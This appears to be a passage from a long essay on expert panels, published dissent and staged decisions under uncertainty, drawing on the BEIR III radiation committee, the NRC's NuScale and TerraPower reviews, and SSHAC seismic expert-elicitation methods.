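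A dissenter in this position should say openly that the dispute is about values. Handler did something similar on the committee's behalf in his cover letter to BEIR III. He told the agency it could use the linear estimates if "social values dictate a conservative approach", the linear-quadratic ones if it wanted the scientists' best judgment, and the quadratic ones if "other considerations" led that way. He was honest about the agency's responsibility, but he also came close to letting an administrator choose a curve because she liked its consequences.

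### False balance and strategic dissent

BEIR III listed 21 living members, two of whom dissented. Printing their statements at the end of the cancer chapter could make the majority and the two dissenters look like three camps of equal size, so a panel should say how many members support each position. That count still partly reflects whom the organisers chose.

False balance can also make the majority's position look better supported than it is. With Radford on one side and Rossi on the other, the preferred curve looked like a sensible middle course, and the report described the alternatives as "more extreme". But lying between two other positions is not evidence for a position, and later evidence moved towards one of the supposed extremes.

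The philosopher Haixin Dang argues for publishing minority reports beside majority ones, because a majority conclusion can obscure the reasons and lines of evidence behind it, which may conflict (*Minority Reports*, 2023). In the radiation case, the agency would have learned nothing from a vote for the linear-quadratic curve about the role of leukaemia in it. But minority reports work best when the majority also answers them. Otherwise, an official who reads both reports may still not know where they disagree.

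A member may also dissent for strategic reasons, such as giving an employer or a political ally something to quote. The ACRS's rule that members try persuasion first offers some protection, because colleagues can criticize a weak objection before it is published. Requiring members to name the step they dispute also helps, because a member who claims that a specific calculation is wrong, rather than complaining vaguely, risks an embarrassing correction.

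Making dissent easier could even reduce strategic behaviour. A stubborn member gains much less by threatening to hold up the report if the others can publish without that member's signature. Both the majority's conclusion and the dissenter's objection stay clear. A committee that badly wants to appear united may still give in, so the right to dissent helps less where everyone treats using it as a disaster.

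### What published disagreement does to trust

Panels that publish dissent have some reason to fear that readers will trust them less. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 48 experimental studies and separated four kinds of uncertainty: gaps in knowledge, error ranges and probabilities, the provisional nature of all science, and disagreement among experts. Most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility, came from experiments in which readers learned that experts disagreed. Disagreement never had a positive effect, while error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none.

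These effects seem to be small. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found an average effect of −0.12 standard deviations for expert disagreement. If readers' scores followed a bell curve, this would move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. Admitting gaps in knowledge had a small positive effect on credibility (0.09). *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) tested all four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans, using climate change, the labelling of genetically modified food and hazards from machinery. The wording usually made no significant difference.

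The effect on some readers can be larger than the average. Gustafson and Rice found that prior beliefs and worldviews often influenced the results, so a dissent on a politically divisive subject may do more damage than one on reactor fuel. Neither the review nor the meta-analysis shows that panels should conceal disagreement. When experts are divided, a reader who becomes less sure of the conclusion may be responding correctly, even though this would be counted as a loss in an experiment that measures only belief.

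Concealing disagreement can also reduce trust later. In 1979 the Academies had to withdraw a report because it did not represent the views of its committee, which is unlikely to have reassured people who had read it. Experiments that question people immediately after showing them a message would not detect a later loss of trust like this.

The difference between disagreement and error ranges suggests a compromise. A panel could include the dissenters' estimates in its published range and explain in the text why the range is so wide. For 10 rads, BEIR III could have printed one range covering all three curves and stated how many members preferred each part of it. Readers would then learn how large the dispute was, as well as that it existed. Nobody appears to have tested whether a range keeps its good effect on readers once they know it reflects disagreement among experts, so this compromise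 is a reasonable guess. Adopting it would at least avoid repeating the omission in the IPCC's 2007 sea-level table.

### When members keep quiet

Writing a good public dissent takes time, colleagues may resent it, and the other side will look for mistakes. The ACRS's "professionalism" test for reappointment adds another risk, because a hostile official could interpret the word to mean agreeableness. The bylaws protect the right to disagree, but they don't remove these burdens.

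Members also have to believe that dissent will achieve something. POGO's *Stifling Dissent* studied dissent channels for staff in US federal agencies and found few public cases in which using them had changed a policy. Some channels only bring a dissent to leaders' attention, while others lead to an investigation and a conclusion. The comparison is loose because agency staff have bosses and most expert panellists do not, but a panellist who expects no reply also has little reason to write a dissent.

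A unanimous report is hard to interpret because some panel members may have doubts they did not express. Suppose four of a panel's fifteen members doubt its conclusion, and each has a 30% chance of saying so in writing, independently of the others. The chance that the report is published without any dissent is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. It will be higher if each doubter also waits for somebody else to dissent first.

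Members who cannot express their views adequately in a report sometimes publish them elsewhere. In 2014, five of the 17 members of a US panel on high blood pressure published an article in a medical journal opposing its advice for people aged 60 and over. The panel had raised the target for systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, from 140 to 150, and the five thought the evidence was too weak to justify the change. A doctor who had read only the guideline could easily have missed their full argument. A large trial in 2015 found that aiming for 120 instead of 140 prevented heart failure and deaths in high-risk patients. The trial did not compare 140 with 150, but it made the dissenters' caution seem wise.

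A confidential poll would make it easier to express doubt. Before approving a report, each member could privately record how far they accept its main conclusion, and the panel could publish the totals without names. The ACRS already elects its officers by secret ballot, so the method would be familiar, though it would have to fit the rules on open meetings. A poll cannot replace a signed dissent, because the totals do not explain what members doubt. Still, if four members recorded doubts, an AI developer would have a reason to ask what further tests they wanted to see. The totals could also show a hesitant member that three colleagues also have doubts, and the four might then write a dissent together.

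## Deciding while a dispute is open

An official who receives a well-argued dissent still has to make a decision. Waiting until every expert is satisfied could take years, but approving the whole project at once means accepting the risk that the dissenters are right. In US reactor licensing, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can instead approve one stage of a project and carry a disputed safety question forward as an "open item" to be resolved at a later decision. Someone must then be responsible for answering the question, and the NRC must still be able to refuse the next stage if the answer is bad.

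### One stage at a time

Companies can get a reactor licensed in two main ways. A company can apply for a construction permit with a preliminary design, then apply for an operating licence when the design is complete. Alternatively, a designer can first seek approval for a reactor design, and a utility can later apply for a combined licence to build and run the reactor at a particular site.

Certification is the stronger form of design approval. It is a formal rule that gives most design questions "finality", meaning the NRC will not normally reopen them when a utility applies for a licence. A standard design approval is only a finding by NRC staff. Companies can cite it in an application, but it does not ensure a licence, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves NuScale uprated SMR design* (2025).

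TerraPower is following the first route at Kemmerer, Wyoming, with a reactor that uses liquid sodium instead of water to carry heat away from the core. In November 2025 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) supported the construction permit, although much of the safety analysis did not yet exist. The ACRS *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* lists eight matters for special attention at the operating licence stage, including sodium fires, earthquakes and the uncertainty in TerraPower's calculations.

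Some of these items are precise enough to act on. TerraPower must show that sodium and air will circulate without pumps and remove enough heat after a shutdown, and that the long air passages this depends on will stay clear. It must also calculate how close the fuel could come to failing. The committee did not ask the NRC staff for a formal reply, so for now its own letter is the main reminder of what it wants.

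The containment is a harder case. Designers of earlier sodium reactors allowed for an accident in which fuel shifts into a more reactive arrangement and releases a burst of energy. TerraPower intends to show that this is too unlikely to design for. It plans to rely on a series of barriers with higher permitted leak rates than in earlier designs, and some of the barriers' components will not have to meet the strictest safety standards. The committee thought it reasonable to expect that TerraPower could justify this approach, partly because the reactor's metal fuel stores less energy than the oxide fuel in older designs. The committee will examine the argument again before the plant runs, but the containment will probably have been built by then.

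A mistake about one of the control rod safeguards would be much easier to correct. An interlock prevents more than one rod from withdrawing at a time, and TerraPower has not yet decided whether to treat it as safety equipment. Upgrading it later might require new electronics and more testing, but probably not demolition.

A rough calculation helps to separate questions that can wait from those that can't. Let *q* be the chance that a design will need fixing, *W* the cost of waiting to find out, *F*₁ the cost of a fix on paper and *F*₂ the cost of the same fix after construction. On cost alone, it makes sense to go ahead if

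*q*(*F*₂ − *F*₁) < *W*.

Suppose waiting costs $100 million, and a fix costs $20 million before construction but $1 billion afterward. Going ahead is then cheaper on average only if the chance of needing the fix is below about 10%. If the later fix would cost just $50 million, going ahead is cheaper even if the fix is certain to be needed. (An AI developer can withdraw a model from its own service, but not the copies that others have downloaded.) The calculation assumes that the regulator will insist on the fix, which may be harder once a company has spent billions.

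### Boron in the NuScale reactor

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, took the second route. At the end of 2016 it applied for certification of a small reactor that needs no pumps to cool its core. The core heats water, which rises through a central chimney called the riser. The water then gives up heat to the steam generators and sinks through the surrounding space, called the downcomer. It contains boron, which limits the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons.

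In some accidents, emergency valves release steam from the reactor vessel into the surrounding steel containment. The steam condenses on the cold wall, and the water flows back to keep the core covered. But boiling leaves most of the boron behind, so boron builds up around the core while nearly pure water collects in the downcomer. If something pushed that water quickly into the core, the chain reaction could restart and the surge of power could damage the fuel.

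NuScale recognised this danger late. It wrote an internal report on the oversight on 27 February 2020, after meetings of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) had drawn attention to the diluted water. The committee described its concern in an April letter. On 1 June, in *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020), it told the staff that it could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety until the issue was resolved. NuScale's estimate of the chance of core damage, three in ten billion per year of a module's operation, had left out boron dilution.

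Meanwhile, the company added holes to the riser so that borated water could mix into the downcomer, and changed the conditions that trigger the emergency valves. At an April meeting, committee member José March-Leuba complained that the modified design depended on ten valves all working, which he called "10 single failure points", according to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*. The holes help only while water covers them, and the water level drops below them when the emergency valves open. The water in the downcomer can then become dangerously dilute within a few hours.

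It does no harm while it stays there. At a meeting on 3 June, committee members asked what would happen when operators added water to return the reactor to its normal shutdown state.

Shanlai Lu, an engineer on the NRC staff, took up their question and concluded that the design was not ready for approval. He objected through non-concurrence, a procedure in which an employee gives written reasons for declining to sign off on a document the agency is preparing to issue. *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (Lu, 2020) examined three ways of adding water. In the worst case, cold spray at the top of the reactor would condense steam there and draw diluted water up from below. Lu's preliminary calculations showed this water filling the whole core in under a minute, which would add about 21 times the reactivity at which a chain reaction can run away almost instantly.

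Lu estimated that such events could damage the core between once in three million years and once in 30,000 years. He started from an accident that opens the valves about once in 1,000 years, counted only the third of the fuel cycle when there is enough boron for dilution to matter, and assumed that operators would make the wrong move between once in 1,000 and once in 100 times. Multiplying these figures gives an upper estimate of once in 300,000 years. Lu described the accident frequency as a minimum, which might explain why his own upper estimate is higher. Even once in 30,000 years is within the NRC's benchmark of once in 10,000 years, but Lu's lowest estimate is still about 1,000 times NuScale's figure.

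Lu refused to concur with five sections of the staff's safety evaluation. He wanted NuScale to add a device that would release boron without pumps, and he thought the company could do so without delaying the review.

Lu's supervisor accepted some of the facts but rejected his conclusion. The NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation* has a strong technical reply to one of Lu's scenarios, the injection of water into the riser. Researchers elsewhere in the agency had found that this could cause a severe surge only if a small pipe broke, the control rods and emergency valves both failed, and operators then added water unusually fast. The researchers also expected water circulating inside the module to mix in some of the boron.

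A second argument is weaker. The supervisor left operator errors out of the main accident analysis because starting the pumps would take several deliberate steps, and because future procedures, which nobody had written, would not tell operators to start them when it was unsafe. The supervisor was also defending an evaluation by their own staff, so Lu did not get an independent judgment at this step.

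The ACRS recommended certification in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor*, dated 29 July 2020. Eight weeks earlier it had been unable to reach a conclusion, but it now found "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk. The redesign had dealt with boron dilution before the emergency valves opened, but there was still no proven method of recovery after they opened. The committee also noted that operators could not measure where the boron was. It left the combined licence applicant to develop a recovery strategy, told the staff to make sure that the strategy would prevent core damage, and asked to review the result. A second letter that day dealt with boron alone.

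So a utility that had not designed the reactor would have answered the question. The staff had proposed to withhold finality from three other parts of the design, including the steam generator tubes, but not from the boron problem. The utility might therefore have argued that the NRC had already accepted the design and that only the operating procedures were open.

Committee members all agreed on what evidence was missing for the steam generator tubes, but disagreed about whether to defer the tubes as well. Some thought NuScale should have finished validating them before receiving any approval. The letter records this view without naming the members who held it.

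### A better open item

Sarah Fields of Uranium Watch, a public interest group, complained at an August meeting that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had not clearly explained its worries about boron, according to a committee meeting summary. A committee member gave a clearer account in October, a month after the staff had granted a standard design approval. *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (March-Leuba, 2020) describes three situations that, to March-Leuba's knowledge, nobody had fully analysed.

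In one scenario, adding water to the containment restarts the chain reaction, and the resulting steam bubbles lift water over the top of the riser. Normal circulation resumes and may sweep more diluted water into the core. In another, the core stays shut down at first, but rising water eventually restores circulation, which pushes pockets of diluted water into the core. The third begins when operators add borated water to the riser, which could leave diluted pockets near the steam generator until circulation resumes.

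March-Leuba accepted that these analyses could wait until engineers had designed the rest of the plant, but he insisted that the applicant perform them and the staff review them before the NRC issued a combined licence. He asked the committee to keep the memo for anyone who later applied to use the design. Someone new to the dispute could have acted on the memo because it specified the missing analyses, the people responsible for them and the decision that had to wait.

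On 4 November the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2020) told the staff that it disagreed with their response to three of its boron recommendations. It did not request a reply, but said it would return to the subject when a company applied for a licence. The Federal Register's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) completed certification of the first design. Later that year, NuScale and a group of western utilities cancelled the Idaho project that was to use NuScale's reactors, so no licence review tested March-Leuba's condition on that project.

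By then NuScale had moved on to a version producing 77 megawatts per module instead of 50. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) returned to the items left open in the earlier review. Four of them show how differently open items can end.

| Matter | What was missing in 2020 | How the 2025 review dealt with it |
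|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling valves | Tests of whether they would still open after long service | NuScale reported its tests, and the committee considered the matter resolved |
| Boron dilution | A proven way for operators to recover after an accident | NuScale added riser holes at several heights and baskets of boron in the containment; the committee considered the matter resolved |
| Gas sampling after an accident | A final design that would not endanger workers or the public | NuScale added a device that prevents combustion, so the plant no longer needs the sampling |
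| Steam generator tubes | Evidence that unstable water flow would not damage them | Operators will limit their time in unstable conditions and inspect the tubes; the first module will provide more evidence |

The boron baskets closely resemble what Lu had proposed, but the committee attributed the change to concerns from the first review in general, so his influence is unclear. Even with the baskets, NuScale calculated only a small margin before the chain reaction could restart. The committee accepted this margin because NuScale had made cautious assumptions and the staff's own simulations supported the result. However, it recommended that NuScale quantify how cautious those assumptions were and that each new load of fuel come with its own demonstration of an adequate margin.

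The case gives some support to staged approval, because the questions were not dropped over five years and NuScale answered most of them with better equipment or tests. But the company had to return to the NRC anyway because it wanted more power from each module. A utility building the first version might have relied on operating procedures instead of baskets. A second review may also defer part of a question again, as happened with the steam generator tubes, where part was deferred until the reactor is running.

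### When the dissenter works for the regulator

NRC employees can use the non-concurrence process to object to a document before the agency issues it. An employee who objects to a decision already in force can file a differing professional opinion (DPO). The NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2020-004* documents one case from start to finish: the employee's submission, the appointment of a panel, its report, a management decision, an appeal with a statement of views, and the appeal decision.

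The employee was John Ma, a senior structural engineer. In September 2020, shortly after the standard design approval, he argued that the building around NuScale's reactors and spent fuel might collapse in the largest earthquake considered in its design. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Must Act to Ensure the NuScale Reactor Building Will Not* (2022) recounts the case. Management dismissed the objection in April 2021, after the panel reviewed it. Andrea Veil, the responsible director, replied that Commission policy did not require staff to verify "with 100 percent certainty" that the building would stand.

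This did not fully answer Ma's argument. He wanted NuScale to follow the normal engineering practice for preventing collapse in conventional buildings, and that practice does not offer 100% certainty either. The dispute was partly about how much proof to require, which the calculations could not settle.

Ma appealed, and in February 2022 he won a partial reversal. The NRC's executive director for operations, Dan Dorman, found that the staff had not adequately documented why they accepted NuScale's practice of averaging the stresses in the structure. He ordered a technical review and asked whether it would affect the approval. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Nuclear Agency Seeks Documentation on Quake Safety of New Reactor Design* (2022) reported that this could lead the agency to re-examine its approval. *U.S. Nuclear Power Regulator Backs NuScale Design After Quake Safety Review* (Gardner, 2022)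 reported that by June the regulator had backed the design again.

Ma received a panel review, an appeal and written replies to his later comments. He exposed a gap in the agency's reasoning but lost his argument about the building's safety. The process took about 21 months, and the approval stood throughout. He may have been wrong, so his loss doesn't show that the channel failed. But NRC employees made every decision in the case, including the final judgment that the reasoning they had failed to document was sound.

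An objection that managers reject does not automatically become an open item. Lu's concern stayed on the agenda largely because the ACRS shared it. A staff member whose concern fell outside the committee's interests would not have that help, so the range of those interests matters.

### Deadlines and a narrower committee

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 May 2025. It limits the ACRS to the minimum the law requires and to "truly novel or noteworthy" licensing issues. It also orders the NRC to set a limit of 18 months for deciding an application to build and operate a new reactor. The NRC may pause that period only if the applicant is at fault. Trump complained that the agency had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without considering the harm that caution did them. Only two of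 the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

The industry's complaint about the ACRS was more specific: its review came at the end, so all the time it took lengthened the wait for a licence. Douglas Weaver, a commissioner who had previously worked on the NRC staff and in industry, described this complaint in the NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026), saying companies saw the review as "running the gauntlet". At the same meeting, the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, recalled that when he worked in industry, an ACRS subcommittee chairman had once asked him for something to put in a report so that the committee would appear to have done its job.

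The committee used to review applications chapter by chapter, after the staff had done the same. Halnon, in *Advancing Reactor Safety Reviews for the Future*, counted 40 meeting days for the first NuScale design, 12 for the second and six for Kemmerer. The number of letters on NuScale fell from 28 to one. These figures only partly support the charge of duplication, because a modified design needs less review than a new one, and a construction permit needs less than a complete design. The committee also finished the second NuScale review two days before Trump signed the order, so it had already cut meetings without the order.

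Critics, including Democrats in Congress, fear the loss of independent review, and the boron case is their best evidence. NuScale's own engineers had overlooked the danger, and the company investigated its mistake after the committee's meetings. Supporters of the narrower remit can answer that the committee raised its safety concerns through a special review of boron, one of five subjects it had singled out, rather than by working through the chapters. A reactor that cools itself with condensed steam would also surely count as novel.

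However, the committee chose those five subjects after an initial review of the chapters. Today one member usually screens a document and recommends whether the committee should review it, and the others discuss the recommendation. This saves time but gives more weight to what one person notices. Boron in reactor water and condensation are both familiar, but the danger came from how they interacted in an unusual layout. Craig Harrington, a committee member, said that a familiar part used in a new way can still qualify for closer review, and that the committee also examines each plant's main safety functions as a whole. These precautions should help, but they are too new to show whether they would catch a problem like NuScale's.

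Deadlines could harm staged approval more than holding fewer meetings would. Dave Petti, the vice chairman, told the commissioners that many construction permit applications lack detailed analyses, which leaves more to be resolved in the operating licence review. He expected the first operating licence reviews of new designs to be more intense, and said they might need extra staff to finish in 18 months. He also worried that staff would feel pressure to accept incomplete applications, because the review period begins when an application is accepted.

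The risks of deferring items can add up even when each item looks safe to defer. If each of Kemmerer's eight items independently had a 95% chance of being resolved satisfactorily, there would be about a 66% chance that all eight were. Petti also pointed out that if the operating licence comes much later, future committee members might have to do the work. The committee therefore plans to start by rereading its construction letters, and the staff appear to be keeping their own items in a database.

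It is easier for a regulator to keep track of an open item than to refuse a licence over it. In 2020, critics of the Idaho project told Greentech Media that unresolved design questions could cause technical and legal trouble after its backers had invested heavily. Executive Order 14300 may add to this problem because it instructs the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction has begun. If those thresholds applied to open items from the construction permit, a company could build first and then argue that the answer it had promised, however poor, did not justify a change. Exempting items listed in the permit would prevent this, and the company would have known about them before it started building.

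Petti described a current dispute of this kind without naming the company. The designer of a new type of reactor wanted to depart from accepted design criteria for its technology, although nobody had operated a comparable reactor. The committee objected and the NRC staff disagreed. Petti acknowledged that the staff could still say no later, but he thought it better to settle the matter at the start. Engineers use those criteria to design the rest of the plant, so changing them late could mean redoing much of the work, which supports his view.

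## Collecting experts' probabilities

The rule for deferring a safety question depended on *q*, the chance that a design would need fixing. Engineers can sometimes estimate such a chance from records of past failures, but there are no such records for an accident that has never happened. Xing and Morrow (2024) explain in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* that regulators often need expert judgment when data are sparse or do not apply, or when an issue is too complex to model accurately. Nuclear regulators in the United States have used expert elicitation to collect these judgments as probabilities since the 1980s, and some of their early attempts went badly.

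### The severe accident study

In 1975 the NRC published a study of reactor accident risks that had no comprehensive analysis of its own uncertainty. The NRC issued a draft of the study's successor, which covered five US plants, in 1987. It published the final version in 1990 as *Severe Accident Risks*, which engineers usually call NUREG-1150. Many processes in a severe accident are too rare or too violent for researchers to have studied them fully. According to *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, the best available information about such a process comes from experts who have worked on it.

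A 1987 review for the NRC found that most earlier uses of expert opinion had relied mainly on the experts' common sense, with little help from specialists in eliciting probabilities. Critics wanted a more varied choice of experts, training to reduce common errors of judgment, full documentation, and results that preserved the experts' uncertainty. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* acknowledges that the final study's procedure was a response to this kind of criticism.

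If the core at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania melted through the reactor vessel, the debris could spread across the containment floor and reach the steel wall. One issue on which specialists disagreed was whether the debris would then melt through the wall and let radioactive material escape.

The organisers used expert panels only for issues like this, which they expected to contribute most to the risk. They chose experts with differing opinions and prepared a written statement of each issue. The answer for the Peach Bottom wall depends heavily on whether water covers the floor, so a question that left this out would have had no single answer. The experts received training in expressing beliefs as probabilities. Each expert then prepared an analysis, and the panel met to discuss them all. Each expert gave probabilities only after the discussion, in a private session. This arrangement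 lets panel members learn from one another's evidence without having to announce a number in front of a senior colleague.

Experts could also divide a question into parts. Suppose two experts both see a 90% chance that the debris reaches the steel wall. One sees a 90% chance that it would then melt through, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The other sees only a 5% chance of that, which makes the overall chance 4.5%. They agree about how far the debris would flow and disagree only about whether it would melt through the wall, so another experiment on the flow would not bring their estimates closer.

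Analysts put the parts back together, combined the experts' answers, let the panel members review the result and documented the reasoning. On the Peach Bottom wall, some experts thought failure was close to certain under some conditions, while others thought it very unlikely. The study weighted the experts equally, so the combined probability fell between the two groups' estimates. This was acceptable for the risk calculation, which had to allow for both possibilities. But the average alone hid the dispute, as it did with the two findings about fish. Later research for the NRC concluded that the wall was very unlikely to fail if there was water on the floor.

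### Two studies of the same earthquakes

The NRC had a worse problem with earthquakes. The US Geological Survey had told it that an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Two groups then estimated how often strong shaking would occur at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, covered 69 sites. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, covered most of them. Both published their main results in 1989.

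Livermore questioned its experts individually about where earthquakes start and how shaking weakens with distance. EPRI put geoscientists into teams to judge earthquake sources, while its own analysts developed and weighted the models of ground motion. Some experts took part in both studies, and the studies' inputs broadly overlapped.

They ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's average estimates of the hazard were consistently higher. A 1997 National Research Council review described the original gap as orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten or more. The median estimates were much closer (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*).

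Averages can differ this much because the probabilities span several powers of ten. Suppose two panels have the same median estimate, one chance in 100,000 per year of damaging shaking, and the uncertainty of each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If *σ* is the standard deviation in natural logarithms, then

mean = median × exp(*σ*²/2).

Two panels agree on the median and differ only in how unsure they are. One sees about a one-in-six chance that the true figure is more than three times the median, and its mean is about 1.8 times the median. The other sees the same chance that the true figure is more than ten times the median, and its mean is about 14 times the median. The means therefore differ almost eightfold. Livermore's ranges were in fact much wider than EPRI's.

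A single expert can have a similar effect. If four experts say one in 100,000 and a fifth says one in 1,000, the average is about one in 4,800, while the median is one in 100,000. The average is 21 times the other four experts' estimate, and the fifth expert accounts for 96% of it.

Livermore had one such expert, a ground-motion specialist labelled AE5. The US Department of Energy standard *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) treated the use of AE5 as a separate issue. The department compared Livermore's averages for its Savannah River Site in South Carolina with and without that expert. Budnitz and colleagues warn that one indefensibly high estimate can outweigh the rest of a panel, as had happened in some studies, and produce an answer that not even the outlying expert would consider representative of specialists in general.

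In 1987 Livermore had traced the gap to three choices: the smallest earthquake that each study counted, the ground-motion models, and a correction for local soil that only Livermore made. This explained the numerical difference but not why competent analysts with much the same knowledge had chosen such different inputs. Livermore later found that the underlying cause was how the experts had been questioned. Once the researchers allowed for this, the studies' averages differed only by small factors. According to DOE, the revised Livermore averages used a narrower range of ground-motion uncertainty and were significantly lower.

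The way experts were interviewed therefore explained most of a dispute that had seemed to be about geology. The new agreement calls for a little caution, because Livermore's researchers already knew that their averages were the higher ones when they revised their study. It is weaker evidence than if the two studies had matched at the first attempt.

### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz. They originally wanted its seven members to reconcile the two studies, but once Livermore had found why the studies differed, they asked them to write a general method instead. The committee concluded that the worst problems in these studies were procedural. Experts had spent too little time arguing face to face, organisers had often decided to weight the experts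 equally before hearing any answers, and responsibility was spread so widely that nobody was clearly accountable for the result.

The committee's main remedy was to separate experts' roles. A proponent argues for a particular model. A resource expert explains a set of data, including its limits, without promoting a conclusion. An evaluator listens to them, challenges their reasoning and judges how much credibility each model deserves. An integrator combines the evaluations into a single probability distribution and takes responsibility for it. The glaciologist who had spent twenty years on ice-cliff models would make a good proponent, because everybody would expect her to defend those models and somebody else would decide how much weight they get.

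People can change roles if they announce it. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2213, 2018), which sets out the current procedure, allows an evaluator to act temporarily as a proponent and then return to being impartial. Some evaluators have used this to reveal weaknesses in their own models, or even to propose leaving those models out.

There are four levels of study, so that sponsors can match the effort to the importance of the question.

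| Level | Who evaluates the evidence | Contact with outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about two | Little or none; the team relies mostly on published work |
| 2 | A small team | The team contacts proponents and resource experts individually |
| 3 | A team of five or more for each main subject | Proponents and resource experts attend workshops |
| 4 | Separate experts or small expert teams, guided by a facilitator | The same workshops, but each expert or team builds its own model and the facilitator combines them |

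Budnitz and colleagues describe how this might work for a large suspension bridge in Illinois. A geologist has found traces of ancient earthquakes in the nearby Wabash Valley and argues that large ones occur every 250 to 500 years on average. The engineers could run a Level 3 study of this claim and use Level 1 for everything else. The evaluators would ask the geologist how precise the dates are, what evidence shows that the earthquakes were large, and what other specialists think. They would also bring in people who interpret the traces differently. Then they would give each interpretation a weight on a logic tree, a diagram in which every branch is a possible model or value.

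A Level 3 study has three workshops. In the first, participants identify the most important questions and the available data. In the second, they hear proponents debate their models. By the third, the evaluators have a draft model and calculations showing which modeling choices affect the hazard estimate most, so they can spend their remaining time on disputes that could change the estimate.

The weights express how uncertain an expert is about the models, and are not votes for the best one. After long discussion at SSHAC's trial workshops, ground-motion experts still disagreed about which model they would use if they could use only one. But when the organisers asked them to spread weights across all the models, their weights were remarkably similar. The experts agreed on how uncertain the science was, which is what an engineer designing a reactor building needs to know.

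SSHAC also distinguished epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce, from aleatory uncertainty, the randomness that would remain. With thousands of years of earthquake records for a site, scientists would know almost exactly how often strong shaking occurs, but they still could not predict how strong next year's worst shaking would be. Disagreement among experts is largely a sign of epistemic uncertainty, so evaluators who treated it as randomness would hide that research could reduce it.

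### Whose range of opinion

In the 1997 version of Level 4, each expert gave their own evaluation of the models and estimated what the whole informed scientific community would think. The facilitator used both judgments to represent the community, treating the panel as a sample of it.

This gave SSHAC a way to deal with outliers. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that a whole region of the United States could have earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, which means total destruction. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a fifth of the total weight. But if the expert admitted to being the only one among a hundred specialists who held it, the facilitator could reduce its weight to a hundredth because it was unrepresentative, without having to declare it wrong.

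The method also let a facilitator consider the experts' reasons. Suppose two experts' estimates differ because one relies on evidence that the other considers irrelevant. NUREG-1150's method would average the estimates. A SSHAC facilitator might decide that the evidence matters for moderate values but not for very low ones, draw a combined curve to match, and ask both experts to criticise it. This uses more of what the experts know, but it gives the facilitator a lot of power.

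In its 1997 review, the National Research Council's panel was "favorably impressed" with the facilitator's role and the two ground-motion workshops. It agreed that choosing experts carefully and handling their discussions skilfully could improve the results. However, the panel doubted that experts could assess the view of the whole informed community on every relevant issue. It also thought that some of the statistics were more sophisticated than the data justified, and that combining opinions by judgment might be at least as valid as using a formula. It noted that much, perhaps most, of the work in a SSHAC study would go into handling uncertainty.

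The panel had also asked the committee to show in detail how past studies led to its recommendations, but did not find those details in the late draft it reviewed. Without them, it was harder to judge how well the lessons followed from the studies.

It seems right to doubt that experts can represent the views of their whole community, because an expert who guesses what a hundred colleagues believe may mostly be describing the views of friends. Even a perfect estimate would show how popular a view was, not whether it was correct. For example, Edward Radford was in the minority on the 1980 radiation committee in arguing that the risk of solid cancers rises in a straight line with dose, but later evidence favoured his position.

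The NRC's current guidance has a different aim. Evaluators must consider the models that the wider community has proposed, but the final distribution should represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the upper and lower limits. Evaluators judge each model on its evidence, however few people support it. They must leave out models they consider indefensible instead of giving them a small weight to appear inclusive. They must also explain each exclusion in writing, which is more useful to a dissenting scientist than a 1% weight, though she may dislike the rule.

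### The peer review panel

No calculation can show that a team has captured the defensible range. As the NRC points out, if such a test existed, nobody would need the procedure. Regulators therefore have to rely on the quality of the process, and much of the responsibility for that quality falls on a separate panel of peer reviewers.

The reviewers follow the study from start to finish. They comment on the plan and the choice of experts, attend the workshops and question the evaluators about their draft model. At the end, they write a closure letter stating whether the team followed the procedure and justified its technical judgments. They are not supposed to ask whether they would have chosen the same weights. If the reviewers came in only at the end, they might find a missing model that the team couldn't add without repeating most of the work.

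Reviewers who work alongside a project for years may start to feel it is partly theirs. The National Research Council's panel faced this problem because the NRC had asked it to comment while SSHAC was still writing. The panel agreed to interact only at "arms-length" and met the committee three times. SSHAC reviewers attend far more meetings, so their independence depends heavily on their restraint.

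A good closure letter shows that a study was careful, but not that its probabilities were accurate. For strong earthquakes at a single site, the probabilities may be impossible to check for centuries. Even so, the procedure has become standard. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the NRC asked every operating US nuclear plant to reassess its earthquake hazard, and all of them now have a Level 3 study to rely on.

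### How an elicitation fails

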